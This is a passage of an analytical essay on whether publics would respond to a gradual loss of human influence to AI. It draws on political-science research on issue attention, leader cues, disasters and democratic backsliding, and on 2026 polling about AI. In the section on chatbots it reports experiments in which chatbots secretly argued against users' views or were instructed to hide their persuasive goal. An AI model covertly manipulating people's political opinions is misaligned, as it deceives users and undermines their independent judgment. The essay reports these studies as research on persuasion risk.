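Companies can also win when an issue gets wide public attention. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, a review of newer research, Culpepper (2021) notes that Swiss business lost national votes on executive pay and immigration but won one on inheritance tax. Business associations were united on the tax and persuaded many voters that it would put small and medium-sized firms out of business. Dutch takeovers also drew public attention in 2017, when foreign companies tried to buy Unilever and the paint maker AkzoNobel. Managers ended up with more protection, through a 2021 law that lets boards take up to 250 days to respond to a hostile bid, as the law firm De Brauw (2021) explains.

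Culpepper now also puts more emphasis on structural power, the influence a firm has because the economy depends on its investment. Irish governments of different parties have looked after American technology companies for decades without needing much persuasion. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government imposed heavy taxes on foreign banks but kept making deals with German car makers, because the country's growth depended on them. If a country comes to rely on a few AI companies in the same way, public anger at them may move its government less than anger at an industry it could more easily do without.

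### What happens to a problem that never peaks?

So far salience has been something an issue either has or lacks, but attention rises and falls. In "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described a cycle with five stages:

1. A serious problem exists and alarms some experts, but the public hasn't noticed.
2. The public discovers it, often after a dramatic event, and is confident that society can fix it.
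3. People realise what a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the arrangements causing the problem.
4. Interest declines as people get discouraged or bored, or feel threatened, and another issue takes its place.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, though more than before its discovery, and the agencies and programmes created at the peak carry on working.

Downs thought problems were most likely to go through the cycle if most people didn't suffer much from them, if the arrangements behind them benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and if they weren't exciting to follow. Relative disempowerment fits fairly well, since most people would be comfortable and better served than before, and administrative software isn't exciting to follow. Downs's account therefore suggests that any public alarm about it might not last.

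If public attention to a problem never peaked, the problem would stay in the first stage. Experts would go on worrying, and conditions could get a good deal worse without a public response. There would also be no burst of enthusiasm to create an agency that kept working on the problem after people lost interest.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones gave a different explanation in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They borrowed the term punctuated equilibrium from evolutionary biology, where it means long periods of stability broken by rapid change. A legislature can deal with only a few issues at a time, so it leaves the rest to small groups of specialists, such as agency officials, committee members and the industry concerned. If everyone else accepts the specialists' favourable picture of their work, policy changes little from year to year. Critics can break the arrangement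 by changing that picture, or by taking the dispute to a court, a state government or a different committee. Each success draws in more people, and policy that hardly moved for decades can change within a few years.

Their best-known example is American civilian nuclear power. In the 1950s most people associated it with cheap energy and progress, and the federal agency that regulated it was also supposed to promote it. From the late 1960s, dissenting scientists and local opponents raised safety concerns in congressional hearings, courts and state commissions, and press coverage turned negative. Orders for new plants had nearly stopped before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand were partly responsible, but the case still shows that opposition to a technology can build without a major disaster.

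Bursts of public attention can also favour an industry. Enthusiasm for nuclear power helped create the pro-industry institutions that critics later had to break up. If a government sets up agencies to promote AI while voters are excited about it, officials there might keep defending AI long after the excitement has passed.

Punctuated equilibrium theory predicts that if public attention to a problem never peaks, specialists will stay in control and make small adjustments that mostly suit the companies they deal with. Policy may fall further behind events, which would make any eventual correction larger, but the theory doesn't predict when a correction would come or guarantee one. Downs is more pessimistic about how long the public stays interested, while Baumgartner and Jones put more weight on what even a short burst of attention can achieve if it changes who makes the decisions. Both accounts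 draw mainly on problems that did eventually get attention, so their predictions about problems that never do are largely extrapolation.

### When attention was high and the majority still lost

In December 2012 a gunman killed twenty children and six staff members at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Polls found that about 90% of Americans supported wider background checks on gun buyers. President Obama campaigned for them, and the story stayed in the news for months. In April 2013 the Senate failed to pass an amendment by Democrat Joe Manchin and Republican Pat Toomey to extend checks to sales at gun shows and online.

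Bouton, Conconi and colleagues (2013), in *The U.S. Senate's failure to pass gun control legislation*, call this the victory of an intense minority over an apathetic majority. This resembles the second row of the table above, where a position with 90% support still loses votes. If this explanation is right, supporters paid attention to gun control but gave it little weight when they voted, so it was never as salient as the news coverage suggested. Even in 2017, when a gunman in Las Vegas killed 58 people, hardly anyone told Gallup that gun control was the country's main problem.

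That can't be the whole explanation, because most senators voted for the amendment. The vote was 54 to 46, but the Senate's rules required 60 votes to pass it. Four Democrats from conservative, mostly rural states voted against it. The Democratic leader supported it but voted no so that he could bring it back later. If all five had voted yes, it would still have been one vote short. Intense opponents made the amendment harder to pass, but party loyalty and the 60-vote rule also mattered.

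The 90% support was also weaker than it looked. In 2016 supporters of wider background checks put them on the ballot in Nevada and Maine, where voters could decide the question on its own. Nevada approved them by less than one percentage point and Maine rejected them. A campaign gives opponents time to raise doubts about details that a one-sentence poll question leaves out.

States had more success where one party controlled the government. Colorado passed wider background checks in 2013, and the law survived even though gun-rights supporters forced recall elections within months that removed two of the state senators responsible. In 2022, after mass shootings in Buffalo, New York, and Uvalde, Texas, Congress passed a law that added checks on buyers under 21. Unlike the 2013 amendment, it did not require checks on all gun-show and online sales.

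## Do people form their own views or follow leaders?

Most Americans had held a view on guns for years before the Senate voted in 2013, but few people have a settled view on whether a benefits agency should let software rank claims. Many will form one only when a pollster asks or a politician they trust takes a side. If they just repeat what leaders tell them, their opinions can't do much to constrain those leaders. The evidence suggests that people often adopt leaders' opinions when they answer surveys, but are much less likely to base their vote on them.

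### Receive, accept, sample

The political scientist John Zaller set out the best-known account of this in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He assumes that people rarely carry around a finished opinion on each issue. They have a mixed collection of considerations, meaning reasons that might tip them one way or the other, and they put an answer together when someone asks. There are three steps:

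1. **Receive.** A person has to come across a message and understand it. People who follow politics closely receive many more messages than people who don't.
2. **Accept.** People tend to resist messages that conflict with their values or party loyalties, but only if they know enough to see the conflict. A Republican who doesn't know that a proposal comes from Democrats has no partisan reason to reject it.
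3. **Sample.** When a pollster asks for an opinion, the person averages whatever considerations come to mind, and recent ones come to mind most easily.

The last step helps explain why people give different answers to the same question a few months apart. Suppose a man has accepted four considerations in favour of automated benefit decisions and two against. If he answers based on one of them, chosen at random, he will support automation two times out of three. If he has just read about a widow who wrongly lost her pension, he will probably oppose it. If he supported it in an earlier poll, he will appear to have changed his mind, though he still has nearly all the same considerations as before.

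The first two steps determine who changes their mind in response to a message:

chance of being persuaded = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it once received

Suppose the leaders of Party A call for a law requiring humans to decide benefit refusals, and Party B's leaders haven't yet said anything. With invented numbers, the model gives:

| How closely voters follow politics | Receive the message | Party A voters who accept it | Party A voters persuaded | Party B voters who accept it | Party B voters persuaded |
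|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly at all | 10% | 80% | 8% | 80% | 8% |
| Somewhat | 50% | 80% | 40% | 50% | 25% |
| Closely | 90% | 80% | 72% | 10% | 9% |

Party A's leaders are best at persuading Party B voters who follow politics somewhat. Those voters hear the leaders' message but don't always recognise that it comes from the other party. Less attentive Party B voters seldom hear it, and the most attentive hear it and reject it.

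If Party B's leaders also support the law, their voters lose their partisan reason to resist it, and persuasion among them rises to Party A's levels of 8%, 40% and 72%. Agreement among leaders therefore produces broad consent, which is strongest among the people who pay the most attention. If Party B's leaders attack the law, their message also reaches mainly attentive voters and widens the 63-point gap in the bottom row.

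Zaller's main historical example was the Vietnam War. In 1964, when most leading politicians supported American policy there, support was highest among well-informed people, liberals and conservatives alike. By 1970 the politicians had split, and well-informed liberals had turned against the war while well-informed conservatives mostly had not.

In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, a reassessment of the book, Zaller (2012) finds the same pattern in a 2008 survey. On eight issues, including taxes, handguns and global warming, Democrats and Republicans were furthest apart among the best informed. In the best-informed quarter of voters, 63% of those who wanted to leave Iraq also wanted government action on global warming, compared with 11% of those who wanted to stay. A view on Iraq has no obvious bearing on climate policy, which suggests that people learned both views from the same leaders.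 Zaller grants that a single survey can't rule out that they reasoned their way to both.

Applied to a gradual loss of human influence to AI, this model implies that if leaders of all parties describe automation as progress, most people will probably go along with it, and the attentive citizens who might otherwise have objected will be the most supportive. Division among leaders at least gives some of the public a reason to object.

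### The evidence that voters follow

People who agree with their party might have adopted its views, or they might have chosen the party because they already held those views. *Follow the Leader?* (Gabriel Lenz, 2012) distinguishes these explanations using repeated surveys of the same people. During the 2000 presidential campaign, for example, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest some of their Social Security taxes in the stock market. As the campaign made the issue prominent, voters learned where the candidates stood. Few switched to the candidate who shared their view. They were more likely to adopt the view of the candidate they already preferred.

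People can't follow a leader's view without knowing what it is, and many don't know. In a poll that Lenz described for YouGov, only about 60% of respondents knew that Barack Obama and the Democrats were more pro-choice than Mitt Romney and the Republicans, although the parties had disagreed about abortion for decades.

In experiments, researchers can vary the leader's position. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope (2019) took issues on which Donald Trump had supported both liberal and conservative positions at different times, and told some Americans about his liberal position and others about his conservative one. Republicans moved towards whichever position they heard, and those who knew least about politics were among the most likely to follow. David Broockman and Daniel Butler (2017) worked with state legislators who sent letters to constituents about issues on which the constituents disagreed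 with them. Constituents often adopted the legislator's position, even when the letter gave hardly any reasons for it.

A survey experiment might exaggerate this effect because participants hear one clear message and answer straight away. But Rune Slothuus and Martin Bisgaard (2021) found a similar effect in real politics. They interviewed the same Danes repeatedly while parties were reversing their positions on unemployment benefits and early retirement, and supporters soon moved toward their party's new position. These were familiar policies that affected people's incomes, so the effect isn't limited to obscure subjects.

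Climate change is closer to gradual disempowerment, since it is also slow and technical. Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins (2012) combined 74 American surveys into a quarterly measure of concern about climate change from 2002 to 2010. They compared it with extreme weather, scientific publications, media coverage, the economy, campaigning by advocacy groups, and what members of Congress said and did. Concern was higher when Democrats in Congress issued more statements, and lower when Republicans cast more votes against environmental bills. The economy also mattered, but extreme weather had no detectable effect on national concern and new scientific information had very little. A follow-up by Carmichael and Brulle (2017) found that part of the politicians' influence came through the amount of media coverage.

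These results are discouraging for anyone who expects experts' warnings to rouse the public. But they come from correlations over fairly few quarters, and politicians may talk about the climate more when voters are already worried. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula (2021) also found that Republican scepticism about climate change tended to follow messages from Democratic politicians in the news, which suggests that Republicans were reacting against the other party as much as listening to their own. If so, a politician who campaigns loudly for AI safety could reduce support for it among the other party's voters.

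### Where leaders have limited influence

Zaller thinks that Lenz's research both supports and undermines the model. It provides some of the best evidence that presidents and candidates can change their supporters' opinions. But Lenz also found that these supporters gave those opinions little weight when choosing whom to vote for. *Voters' choices based on performance, not policy* (2012), a summary of Lenz's book, explains that they were more likely to judge politicians on performance. So when a leader persuades supporters to back AI regulation, polls may show more support for it without any politician gaining votes.

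Zaller also argues that some opinions are beyond leaders' control. He gives racism, fear of communism and hatred of taxes as examples from American history. Politicians can sometimes change such attitudes but often don't dare to try. He calls some of these opinions latent, meaning polls may not show them until something brings them out. In 1963 President Kennedy believed voters would throw him out if he let South Vietnam fall to the communists. Polls at the time showed no such public commitment to South Vietnam, but Kennedy acted as though it existed, and Zaller thinks he may well have been right. Politicians could act the same way on AI if they expect voters to punish them for future job losses.

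In real politics, leaders choose their positions partly by guessing what the public will accept, which complicates the experiments. A researcher can tell Republicans that Trump supports a liberal policy, but Trump might avoid that policy because he expects Republicans to hate it.

The public's thermostatic reactions to policy also count against the idea that people simply follow leaders. In *Who Leads?*, Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019) used tweets to test who moves first on an issue. They collected 651,116 tweets by members of the US Congress in 2013 and 2014, along with tweets from random American users, people who followed major news outlets, and supporters of each party. A computer model sorted the tweets into topics, 46 of which were political issues. They then checked whether a rise in one group's attention to an issue predicted a rise in another's over the next 15 days, accounting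 for coverage by 36 large media outlets.

Members of Congress and their supporters influenced each other's attention to issues, but Congress followed more than it led. When Republican supporters' attention to an issue rose by ten percentage points for a day, members of both parties in Congress later gave it about three points more attention in total. A ten-point rise among members of Congress predicted an increase of only about one point among Republican supporters. Legislators mostly followed people who already supported them, and changes in the general public's attention had little apparent effect on Congress.

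These results are about attention rather than positions, so they conflict with the experiments less than they seem to. A party's supporters might get their representatives to talk about AI and then accept whatever they decide to say about it. The study also can't prove causation, since an outside event might have caught the attention of active supporters a day before it reached politicians. Members of Congress tweet about politics far more than their supporters do, so a ten-point rise in attention is more unusual among supporters than among members.

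### What are leaders telling people about AI?

The public has had unusually mixed cues about AI. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, and other company leaders backed the call. In November Amodei proposed a law that would include outside testing of the most advanced systems and let the government block risky training. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself.

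Warnings from inside an industry may be more convincing than those from its usual critics, because insiders have money and careers at stake. Sacks's reply gives people a reason to reject the warning without assessing the risk. In Zaller's terms, it affects the second step. A conservative who distrusts both big companies and regulation can now see the proposal as combining the two.

Party leaders have been less clear. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, describes President Trump as pushing to develop AI as fast as possible and attacking "doomers" online, while other Republicans took more nuanced positions. Democrats agreed that AI was urgent but not on what to do about it. Voters therefore had trouble telling what either party planned and had no clear party line to follow.

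This may be why polls in September 2026 differed on which party voters trusted on AI. Rothschild reports a New York Times/Siena poll in which Republicans led Democrats by 42% to 40%, within the margin of error. AI was the only issue in the poll where Republicans led. A week later, Rasmussen Reports, in *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* (2026), found a "significant advantage" for Democrats. At the end of the month, Democrats led by 42% to 29% in Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026).

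The Siena and Quinnipiac polls found nearly the same Democratic share and differed almost entirely in the Republican share. In the Quinnipiac poll, 13% said there was no difference between the parties on AI and another 16% had no opinion. No more than 6% had no opinion on any of the six other issues, which included the economy and immigration. Most likely, many voters haven't decided whom to trust on AI, and small differences in wording or in the sample can shift the results either way. Either party would be mistaken to treat any of these polls as evidence of a firm advantage.

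### Would it matter if AI became a partisan issue?

Democrats and Republicans already disagree about how dangerous AI is. In a September 2026 survey reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. That gap could exist because people follow their party's leaders, or because Democrats distrust the current administration.

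Democratic and Republican voters differ much less over AI safety than over Trump's handling of AI. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, while 4% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans approved of the president's handling of AI. Another 42% of Republicans weren't sure, which suggests that many Republicans had not connected their preference for safety with a judgment of Trump.

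Republicans have also not followed the president on building data centres for AI, at least near their own homes. They opposed a local data centre by 52% to 18% in UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026). Even the strongest supporters of Trump's MAGA movement opposed one by 42% to 25%. People can decide that they dislike noise and higher electricity bills without a politician's guidance, but they may depend on politicians much more for a view on how an agency uses software.

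So a full partisan split is possible but hasn't happened yet. Zaller's reassessment suggests what could cause one. In 1992 he imagined experts in each political camp developing ideas that politicians then passed on to the public. He now thinks that interest groups and activists matter more, because they help choose a party's candidates and want commitments on particular issues in return. If he is right, party positions on AI will depend less on researchers' arguments than on which organised groups join each party's coalition. Unions worried about jobs might pull Democrats towards restricting AI, and AI companies that spend money on elections might pull either party away from restrictions.

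A partisan split could greatly weaken public pressure while barely changing overall support in the polls. Suppose two parties have the same number of voters, and 80% of each party's voters want a law requiring human decisions on benefits. After the leaders take opposite sides, support rises to 95% in one party and falls to 45% in the other. Overall support is still 70%, a large majority, but most of the second party's voters no longer want the law. If legislators listen mainly to their own supporters, as Barberá and colleagues found, those in the second party no longer have a reason to vote for it. The Senate's 60-vote rule would then usually stop the first party from passing it alone.

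A party can also help people who object to automation by taking up their cause. It gives them a candidate to vote for, and it can pass laws in states it controls, as happened in Colorado with background checks. It also has a motive to keep reminding voters about a slow process that might otherwise drop out of the news. But the laws may last only as long as the party's majority.

The effect of partisanship depends on what the parties would have done without it. A split weakens the public's influence if both parties would otherwise have supported limits on AI, but it may be the only way to get a debate if both would otherwise have let automation proceed with little discussion. American climate politics shows that a split can last for a generation. Zaller's model suggests that better public information won't end it, since the best-informed people are the most divided.

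### Chatbots as a new source of cues

Zaller's book assumes that political messages come from people, usually through the news. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to AI chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. During the 2026 midterms, some American campaigns also experimented with AI systems that exchange text messages with voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). This is a new problem for a public that wants to restrain AI, because the companies it wants to restrain also build the systems that many people will ask for advice.

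In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured how persuasive AI systems can be. In four experiments, 6,923 people took part in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the experiments on opinions, participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked with either an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

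The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies, researched them for about eight hours, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned after two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

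| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems changed agreement by about 13 points, and no individual human in the first two experiments reliably beat them. In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

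The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how much people changed their minds than the number of accurate claims. Participants were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate, so more information doesn't guarantee a better-informed public.

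Most of the effect faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. For the charity, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. A campaign that reached voters the day before a referendum could benefit from the full effect, but a company seeking to change public attitudes for years would have to keep the conversations going.

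### Covert and open persuasion

Participants in these experiments had agreed to discuss a policy, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, but voters can ignore a campaign's message. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) makes this point by applying Zaller's first two steps to chatbots, which have to reach people before they can persuade them. If a campaign texts a million voters and 2% have a full conversation that moves them by 13 points, average opinion across the million moves by about a quarter of a point.

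One way around this is to influence people in conversations they are already having. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* by randomly dividing 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that secretly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot but then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

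Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a question with two answers, the effects were equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force anyone to have the kind of conversation that changes opinions.

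Other evidence suggests that openness can make a chatbot less persuasive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to the same persuasive chatbot after different kinds of disclosure. Support for a policy rose by 12.6 points with no disclosure and by 13.1 with a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, which is not a meaningful difference. Almost everyone already knew they were talking to a machine. When participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its persuasive goal, support rose by only 6.3 points, and people argued back more.

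The open conversation in Velez and colleagues' experiment probably worked better because it focused on the policy, whereas the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up. People who want to influence the public with AI must therefore choose between hiding their purpose, which gives them few chances to persuade, and holding a focused conversation with the minority who are willing. The worst case for the public is a focused conversation whose purpose stays hidden, for example when someone asks a chatbot about an AI law and the chatbot's maker has an interest in the answer. European rules that took effect in August 2026 require chatbots to identify themselves as AI, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's evidence suggests that this would do little to protect that person.

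The small covert effect also comes from one policy over eight weeks, with a chatbot arguing against people's existing views. It doesn't show what would happen over several years, or on an issue where people have no view yet. Even a one-point shift could decide a close referendum. Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility that a company could affect political contests by deciding which positions its models will argue for. If the leading chatbots argued well for automation and poorly for limits on it, people who asked for help with a campaign against automation would be at a disadvantage, even if no one had deceived them.

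So far there is little evidence that AI persuasion has large effects outside experiments. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if mass persuasion were easy, evidence of it should be visible by now, because campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to AI systems.

Party leaders can also teach people to resist persuasion by AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people argued back less when they thought they were talking to an AI, because they assumed that a machine wouldn't change its mind. They were more persuaded as a result. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT, after telling some of them that the chatbot was biased against their party. That short message made people push back more and reduced persuasion by 28%. If politicians start attacking particular chatbots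 as partisan, their supporters may trust AI less both when it argues for its makers' interests and when it correctly tells them that they are losing influence.

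## Do publics react to harm that is gradual and spread thin?

Sudden, visible harm, such as an oil tanker running aground, can turn the public against an industry before party leaders have taken a position. But people could lose influence to AI with few events like that, so better comparisons are warming weather, the slow erosion of a democracy, and earlier waves of automation. People do react in these cases, though often late, and they sometimes blame the wrong thing.

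### Why some disasters change the law

In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off the coast of Alaska. Members of Congress had argued about oil spills for years without passing a major law. In 1990 they passed the Oil Pollution Act, which substantially changed how the United States prevents and responds to spills. Political scientists call the spill a focusing event, meaning a sudden, visible harm that draws public and official attention to a problem.

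*After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. It defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare, and harmful or revealing of possible harm to a particular place or group. The public and officials learn about it at roughly the same time. Birkland says "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand whether a disaster will have much effect on policy, and many have none.

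A disaster is more useful to people who already know what they want from the government. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on the book compare congressional testimony on earthquakes and hurricanes. When a hearing wasn't about a specific earthquake, earthquake witnesses mostly discussed the national programme for reducing earthquake damage. Hurricane witnesses mostly discussed disaster relief, whether or not the hearing was about a specific storm. A community of scientists and engineers pressed for safer buildings between earthquakes, but there was no comparable group for hurricanes.

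Public attention can also lead to an argument instead of a law. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of school shootings, after which each side tries to fill the debate with its own explanation and solution. Even when a government acts, it may not have learned anything from the disaster. A brief from the Scholars Strategy Network notes that the United States created its Department of Homeland Security two days before it set up the commission to investigate the attacks of September 11, 2001.

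In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Birkland and two colleagues argue that COVID-19 fits the definition of a focusing event poorly, because it spread over weeks, affected the whole world, and was familiar to health officials before most of the public had heard of it. It still dominated the agenda in Congress, which passed eleven laws in response between March and August 2020, including a $2 trillion relief package. Nearly all of this legislation paid for relief, testing and care, or made existing programmes more flexible, and none of it was meant to prevent another pandemic. Congress was still in the middle of the emergency, so this evidence is early, but it shows that a problem can get enormous public attention without lawmakers addressing its cause.

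A gradual loss of influence to AI would fit Birkland's definition even less well than COVID-19 did. Nobody dies when an agency lets its experienced staff go, and the agency and its software supplier know about it long before the public does. However, DeLeo and colleagues find that statistics showing harm can have the same effect as a sudden disaster if they accumulate fast enough, as they did in the 2009 swine flu pandemic and the 2014 Ebola epidemic. They add that one event is seldom enough and change tends to come after several. So a jump in unemployment over two or three quarters, or a series of scandals at different agencies, might do for AI what the Exxon Valdez did for oil spills, but the same number of lost jobs spread over fifteen years probably wouldn't.

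### Do voters reward prevention?

Even if voters react strongly once harm has occurred, politicians will try to prevent it only if they expect some credit for prevention too. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether voters give that credit, using spending on natural disasters and the results of the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They had data on nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties, so they could see how a county's vote changed when the federal government spent more there.

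When disaster relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 spent. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning, won no detectable votes.

Healy and Malhotra nevertheless estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within a single four-year term. They assume the benefit then shrinks by about a third every term, since flood defences wear out and people could have invested the money elsewhere. Adding up all the later terms gives a total of about $15. This is an average for the projects the government chose to fund, and the next one on the list might be worth less. Despite these returns, from 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

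Healy and Malhotra looked for reasons voters ignored preparedness. Voters didn't reward projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so credit going to the wrong president probably wasn't the main problem. Voters didn't reward especially large projects either. Relief spending won votes only when the money went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost their crops, and not when it helped a whole community, for example by clearing debris.

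Voters still favour prevention when asked. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) asked 2,932 Americans whether they would prioritise disaster prevention or relief, and 69% chose prevention while 20% chose relief. Even among Trump voters and people with little trust in government, a clear majority chose prevention. Participants then judged hypothetical governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

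Respondents can easily sound responsible in surveys like this, and the sample was not random. But people also vote for prevention when they have to pay for it. Gilens and colleagues found 11 general-election referendums since 1990 in which state legislatures asked voters to approve measures devoted to disaster preparedness. Voters passed 82% of them, compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures put on general-election ballots over a similar period.

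The two sets of results are compatible if voters like prevention but rarely find out that anyone is doing it. The survey told people what each governor had done, and a referendum puts the question in front of them. In ordinary politics, a flood defence that works produces no news. Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) found in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* that the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. According to the 2035 Initiative's summary of the study, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically assume that people care more about relief.

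Governments would get especially little credit for preventing a loss of human influence. Suppose a law requires a benefits agency to keep enough experienced staff to overrule its software, so the agency never loses control of its decisions. Voters would see only the cost of the salaries. If the government instead let the jobs go and sent the clerks a monthly payment, the clerks would know that the government had helped them. If voters treat automation the way they treat floods, governments will have more reason to compensate people than to protect their position. Compensation might prevent absolute disempowerment for as long as it lasted, while relative disempowerment continued.

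### How quickly the unusual becomes normal

People judge whether something is unusual by comparing it with what they remember, and their memories are short. In *Rapidly Declining Remarkability of Temperature Anomalies May Obscure Public Perception of Climate Change* (2019), Frances Moore, Nick Obradovich and colleagues used more than two billion Twitter posts to track how often people in each American county talked about the weather each week. People commented more when the temperature was unusual for the place and season, but much less if similar temperatures had occurred in the last few years. They based their sense of normal on the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier.

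The researchers also measured the mood of the posts. Extreme temperatures kept making people gloomier even after they had stopped remarking on them. So people still minded the new weather, though they no longer found it strange.

A simple model shows what this could mean for slow change in general. Suppose people's idea of normal is the average of conditions between two and eight years ago. If something changes by the same amount, r, every year, that average equals its level five years ago. The change people perceive is then:

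perceived change = 5 × r

The number of years since the change began doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose human officials decide 90% of benefit refusals, and their share falls by three percentage points a year:

| Years since the change began | Share decided by humans | Actual loss (points) | Perceived loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 30 | 15 |
| 20 | 30% | 60 | 15 |
| 30 | 0% | 90 | 15 |

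After thirty years humans decide nothing, but the loss has never felt larger than it did in the first decade. If the share fell by nine points a year instead, it would reach zero in ten years and the perceived loss would be 45 points. The speed of the loss therefore strongly affects whether people notice it. This is one of the better reasons to expect a public reaction to AI, which has developed much faster than the climate has warmed.

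The model extrapolates far beyond the evidence. Twitter users' remarks about the weather aren't political demands, and nobody has measured how quickly people get used to automated government. The real effect could be weaker, because people remember how their own jobs used to work, and unions and journalists can look up old staffing figures. It could also be stronger, because claimants can't perceive what share of refusals a human decided the way anyone can feel a hot day.

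### Would people recognise the early steps?

Democratic erosion is probably the closest political comparison. Elected leaders weaken courts, elections and the press a little at a time, usually with a respectable reason for each step, and the early steps can make later ones harder to resist. An important difference is that democratic erosion usually has a leader whom voters can remove, while gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone planning it.

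Clayton (2022), in *The Public's Response to Democratic Backsliding*, tested whether Americans recognise an early step as a threat. In the first experiment, 2,914 people read about events in another state. Some read that the legislature had passed a law, based on an Arizona bill, allowing it to review the vote count and accept or reject election results. Others also read that the party in control then lost the next election, alleged fraud with very little evidence, and used the law to throw out the result. A control group read about an action that didn't threaten democracy.

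| What people read about | Saw a threat to democracy | Supported the action |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless action | 43.8% | 58.4% |
| The law | 64.8% | 44.5% |
| The law and its later use | 75.1% | About a third |

Most people recognised the early step as a threat, which is more than some theories of stealthy erosion would predict. But 44% saw a threat in a harmless action, so part of this recognition seems to have been general suspicion of politicians. And more than four in ten supported a law that would let politicians cancel an election.

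A second experiment, with 2,694 people, added a statement from one of the law's sponsors. When the sponsor said the law would strengthen democracy by preventing fraud, the share who saw a threat fell from 68% to 53%, and support rose from 34% to 49%. Promising to protect voting rights had almost as large an effect. Party loyalty mattered even more, with support for the same law 32 to 42 percentage points higher when people's own party had passed it.

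The early steps in a gradual loss of influence to AI would be harder to recognise than the one in Clayton's experiment. A law that lets a legislature reject election results sounds alarming even to someone who knows nothing about the subject, but a contract for software that ranks benefit claims does not. The official who signs the contract can truthfully say that people will get their money sooner.

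Clayton studied a single step, while Yeung (2025), in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, tested whether the order of a series of steps matters. In January 2024, 4,234 Americans read about a hypothetical governor of their own state who took six actions, three months apart. The governor shared their policy views and, unless they were independents, their party, which should have made them reluctant to object. After each action, respondents said whether they would vote to remove the governor in a recall election.

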